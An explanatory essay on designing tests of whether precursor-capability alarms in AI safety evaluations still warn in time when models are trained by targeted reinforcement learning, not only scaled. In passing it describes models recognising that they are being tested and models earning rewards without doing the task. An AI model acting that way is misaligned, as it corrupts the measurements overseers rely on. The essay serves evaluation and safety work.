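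A model's score can change for reasons that have little to do with ability. Chen and colleagues found that the original model scored higher on every benchmark when a correct answer was accepted anywhere in its response, not only in the expected place. Part of the apparent gain from brief reinforcement learning may therefore come from learning to present answers properly. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also distort any score. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental OpenAI training run.

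*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the original model is to solving the task. Training makes success more reliable on tasks the model can already solve, and new behaviour is more likely on tasks near the limit of its ability. The same precursor could therefore be dependable for one target but miss a slightly harder one. A precursor that closely resembles the target is more likely to respond to training in the same way, but it gives less advance warning.

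## Testing a precursor under a second driver

Evaluators can test whether a precursor carries over from compute scaling to targeted reinforcement learning much as Dai and colleagues tested the yeast signals. The evaluators train one model along both paths and compare the precursor at equal progress towards the target. For a first attempt, the target can be harmless, such as solving an unusually hard kind of programming problem.

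### State what the alarm should do

The claim to test is that the precursor passes its alarm level before the target passes its danger level. In an invented example, the precursor is a score on 100 short programming tasks, with an alarm level of 40%, and the target is a score on 100 long ones, with a danger level of 20%. The evaluator should also state how much notice the alarm must give and which kinds of training the claim covers.

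Some proposals treat precursors as necessary. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform the action in question. Solving short programming tasks may well be necessary for solving long ones, but if a model can manage the long ones once it solves 25% of the short ones, an alarm set at 40% comes too late.

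The target needs a score that can show partial progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) favors tests with intermediate milestones over pass-or-fail tests. If the target score stays at 0% until the model suddenly passes, the evaluator cannot see how close either path has come. The precursor and target tasks must also be separate, or their scores will rise together regardless of the training.

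Evaluators should fix both levels before they see any results. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), treats this kind of preregistration as good practice for AI evaluations generally.

### Train along two paths

Both paths should start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). On the scaling path, the developer continues pretraining on more general text. On the other path, the developer stops pretraining and rewards the model for success on tasks like the target, leaving out tasks like the precursor to make the test deliberately hard for the precursor. To cover model size as well, the developer has to train models of several sizes and start both paths from each.

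The chess study by Shen and colleagues came closest to this part of the design. For four model sizes, they took checkpoints at 8 to 11 levels of pretraining compute and ran reinforcement learning from them for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. For their maths check, they first trained each checkpoint further while shrinking the parameter updates, as happens at the end of a full run. Without this step, an evaluator would be comparing interrupted models with finished ones.

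Raw pretrained models are hard to test because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. In *No Second Run* (2026), the average score of raw checkpoints fell from 61.41 to 60.76 as pretraining went on, while the average after fine-tuning rose from 66.22 to 66.83. Both changes are small, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes the same problem across many model families. Models pretrained with more compute often scored lower than those pretrained with less, but the performance attainable after post-training rose consistently with compute.

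The evaluator should therefore give every checkpoint the same short round of fine-tuning before testing it, including the one both paths share. A precursor score that rises and falls along the scaling path is a sign that the test is measuring something other than ability.

Fine-tuning may change what reinforcement learning does afterwards. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint let the model solve a wider range of school maths problems, but after fine-tuning it mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. It is safest to apply fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the order the developer uses.

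Another run with rewards for unrelated tasks is a useful control. If the target score also rises in that run, some of the gain comes from reinforcement learning in general, for instance from learning to present answers properly.

### Draw out both abilities equally

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned in its evaluation protocol that results can easily mislead unless evaluators deliberately try to draw those abilities out. Here that effort has to be equal across both tests and all checkpoints, with the same number of attempts, reasoning allowance, tools and time spent improving the prompts.

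Using one prompt everywhere would not achieve this. In *No Second Run*, the ranking of test formats changed from one checkpoint to the next, so a fixed format would have favoured some checkpoints over others. *No Second Run* therefore took the best score across formats, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. To guard against this, the International Network suggests choosing the settings on one portion of the tasks and reporting results from another. It suggests 20–30% for the second portion as a starting point, so an evaluator who wants to report on 100 tasks would need roughly 400 of each kind. Reinforcement learning needs additional, separate tasks.

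Refusals can distort the comparison too. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the specially trained version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. Only part of that gain was new ability, and the rest was greater willingness to answer. Evaluators should therefore remove refusals from the starting checkpoint as well, and should be suspicious of a target score that jumps as soon as reinforcement learning begins and then stays flat.

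### Plot the precursor against the target

The evaluator now plots each checkpoint with the precursor on the horizontal axis and the target on the vertical axis, leaving out compute. If the paths under both drivers follow one curve, the alarm level carries over from one driver to the other. Any point above the danger level and left of the alarm level is a failure.

| Path (all numbers invented) | Precursor | Target | Alarm at 40% |
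|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 20%, 40%, 60% | 0%, 5%, 20% | sounds with the target at 5% |
| Reinforcement learning on the target | 20%, 25%, 28%, 30% | 0%, 8%, 22%, 45% | never sounds |
| Reinforcement learning on the precursor | 20%, 45%, 70% | 0%, 1%, 3% | sounds with the target at 1% or less |

The alarm works well under scaling, but training on the target takes the model far past the danger level while the precursor gains only ten points, so the alarm never sounds. Training on the precursor produces a false alarm, which might lead the developer to delay a harmless model. After a few such cases, people would probably start to ignore the alarm.

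With 100 tasks, a score of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09

The model's true score is therefore probably between 21% and 39%, and even the top of that range is below the alarm level. It is harder to tell when the danger begins, because the target score of 22% has a margin of error of about 8 points and the model may not have reached 20% yet. Separating 22% from 20% with confidence would take about 1,650 tasks. Training on to the next checkpoint, where the target score is 45%, would probably settle the matter and take fewer resources. Repeating each task several times would reduce the randomness in the model's answers, but not the risk that the 100 tasks are unrepresentative.

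### Set the alarm on one path and score it on the other

The evaluator sets the alarm level using only the scaling path, then applies it unchanged to the reinforcement learning runs. A miss is a run in which the target passes its danger level before the alarm sounds. A false alarm is a run in which the alarm sounds but the target stays below its danger level for an agreed period afterwards. The length of this period matters because the target may still pass its danger level with more training.

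Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so evaluators should count runs rather than checkpoints. One clear miss refutes the claim that the alarm always works, but it gives little idea of how often the alarm fails. If ten runs produce no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is still 26%. Thirty runs without a miss would lower that limit to about 10%.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) scored an alarm in this way, although it varied training settings and data and did not include reinforcement learning. The target was induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The precursor was a component that attends to the previous token, which induction builds on. In 30 runs of a small language model, the alarm came a median of 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the run. Howe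 then tested the rule, unchanged, on a wider model and on a new artificial language. Induction appeared within the predicted range in all 10 runs of the wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on the new language.

That success did not extend to every change. Halving the size of the parameter adjustments made the gap between alarm and target 2.27 times as long, so a forecast of "975 steps from now" would have been badly wrong. A proportional rule did better, since the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the target across 80 runs.

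To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not learn induction, either because the training text contained no repetition or because the model had too few layers. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without induction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was blocked. This is a real case of the false alarm in the invented example. Evaluators should include blocked runs like these, because they cannot measure a false-alarm rate from runs that all reach the target.

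In another of Howe's experiments, on image recognition, a finely tuned alarm had the best record on ordinary runs, where it gave 10,400 steps of notice, but it gave none when changes to the training shifted the timing of learning. A simpler alarm still gave thousands of steps of notice, though it was more prone to false alarms elsewhere. An evaluator would do well to test both kinds of alarm under the second driver. Howe's work is a single-author preprint about very small models, so it is more useful as a template for scoring alarms than as evidence about how large models behave.

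### Change both drivers together

The evaluator should also test combinations of the two drivers, for example three base models, each tested at three amounts of reinforcement learning. A smaller base model with more reinforcement learning is the closest equivalent to the yeast simulation in which the signal faded as resilience fell.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company replaces a large model that scores 40% on the precursor and 5% on the target. The new model is smaller, has had much more training on long tasks, and scores 24% on the precursor and 30% on the target. Anyone watching only the precursor would see it fall by 16 points and might conclude that the new model was safer.

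Shen and colleagues used their fitted equation to estimate how best to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning for chess. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. A developer who followed such a rule would change both drivers with every new model, so an alarm calibrated on pretraining alone would not match the way those models were scaled. Most test runs should therefore use combinations that developers are likely to choose, with a few that pair a small model with heavy reinforcement learning to cover an extreme case.

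Adding a new base model is probably more informative than repeating the same run many times. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined eighteen runs on two base models and found that independent runs improved many of the same problems, but which problems improved depended on the base model. Ten runs on one base model could therefore agree closely and still poorly predict which problems would improve on the next.

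### When the precursor fails

The simplest fix is to set a separate alarm level for each driver. In the invented example, an alarm set at 25% on the short tasks would sound at a target score of 8% if the model were trained on the target. Under scaling, it would sound far too early, at a target score of only about 1%. The 25% level is also close to the starting score. A model whose true success rate on short tasks is 20% has a 13% chance of scoring at least 25 out of 100 each time it takes the test, so the evaluator would need several hundred more tasks to avoid frequent false alarms. Setting separate levels also requires knowing how the model gained its ability, which is difficult when developers combine methods.

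Several precursors might catch what one misses. Suppose three alarms each miss 20% of dangerous runs and go off in 10% of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, acting on any one alarm would cut misses to 0.8% but raise false alarms to 27%. The errors probably aren't independent, because training aimed narrowly at the target could bypass all three precursors. Requiring two signals together reduces false alarms but increases misses. When Howe required both the internal component and early signs of the behaviour, the false alarms in the specially designed language disappeared. That combination suits a precursor that developers train directly, but it doesn't help when a precursor fails to rise.

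A more dependable remedy is to test the target directly after seriously trying to train the model towards it. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss. For hacking, they trained the model on 264 competition security challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test, where scores rose only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, the model failed every time unless it received hints. Biology scores improved more, largely because the model stopped refusing and made better use of web browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this training did not bring the model to the "High" capability level in either field.

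Such a test does not depend on any precursor. It also gives a rough safety margin, because if a well-funded attempt to reach the danger level fails, a weaker attempt with similar methods will probably fail too. This margin depends on how strong the first attempt was, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and left out some skills, such as finding unknown flaws in real software. A score of 0% on the simulated networks also doesn't show how close the model is to succeeding. Repeated attempts can help measure this. For the professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them, a figure that evaluators could track from model to model. Another drawback is that the developer has to create the dangerous model it is worried about and then keep it secure.

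Evaluators also have to decide when to test again. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, allows lighter tests at trigger points based on measures such as time, training compute, stage of development or compute at the time of use. For targeted reinforcement learning, a better trigger would be progress in the training itself, such as every five-point rise in the success rate on the rewarded tasks. Developers already record that rate. It can mislead if the model finds a way to earn rewards without doing the task, but the extra test then takes little effort. Testing the target directly at these points seems best for any capability that a developer trains deliberately. Precursors remain useful for capabilities that arise as a side effect, where nobody is monitoring the target.

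### Notice in days and the cost of finding out

A gap between two scores has to become a number of days before anyone can plan around it. In the worst case, the model passes the alarm level just after a test, which leaves

time to respond = time from alarm to danger − time between tests − time to get results

Suppose tests take place every 30 days and results take 10 days to arrive. If 180 days separate alarm and danger under scaling, the developer has at least 140 days to prepare. In the invented training run on the target, suppose the checkpoints are three days apart and the alarm level is 25%. The model would pass the danger level less than three days after the alarm level, before any results arrived. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that evaluators cannot test constantly in practice. A developer can gain time by pausing the run at each trigger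 point until the results are in, but this is not possible when outsiders are training a model they have downloaded.

The cost depends mostly on the size of the models. For a chess model with 50 million parameters, Shen and colleagues needed about 160 hours on a high-end processor for 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Nine such runs would cost less than $5,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million, and nine attempts on that scale would cost $9 million or more.

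A sensible compromise is to run the full set of combinations on small models and only two or three on a large one. Evaluators might not need every combination even on the small models. When Shen and colleagues left out each of their runs in turn and predicted it from the others, the predictions were good as long as they knew the model's pretraining loss. But they predicted only a single score, within the range of models they had already trained. Evaluators still need the large runs because a precursor could transfer in small models and fail in large ones.

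### Training methods that nobody has tested

No test covers every future training method. An alarm that works under pretraining and one kind of reinforcement learning might fail when a model learns from a stronger model's answers, or under a method that does not exist yet. Testing under a second driver is therefore much better at rejecting bad alarms than at proving good ones. Still, training on the target while leaving out the precursor is a demanding case, and an alarm that still works in that case across several base models deserves more trust than one tried only under scaling.

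Howe recommends rechecking an alarm after any change in training that could alter how quickly the ability appears. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if a material change in how they develop models could foreseeably make the risk unacceptable. A developer could recheck an alarm with fairly few resources if it kept the small starting models, the frozen alarm level and a private set of tasks. It could then try each new training method on the small models before using it on a large one.
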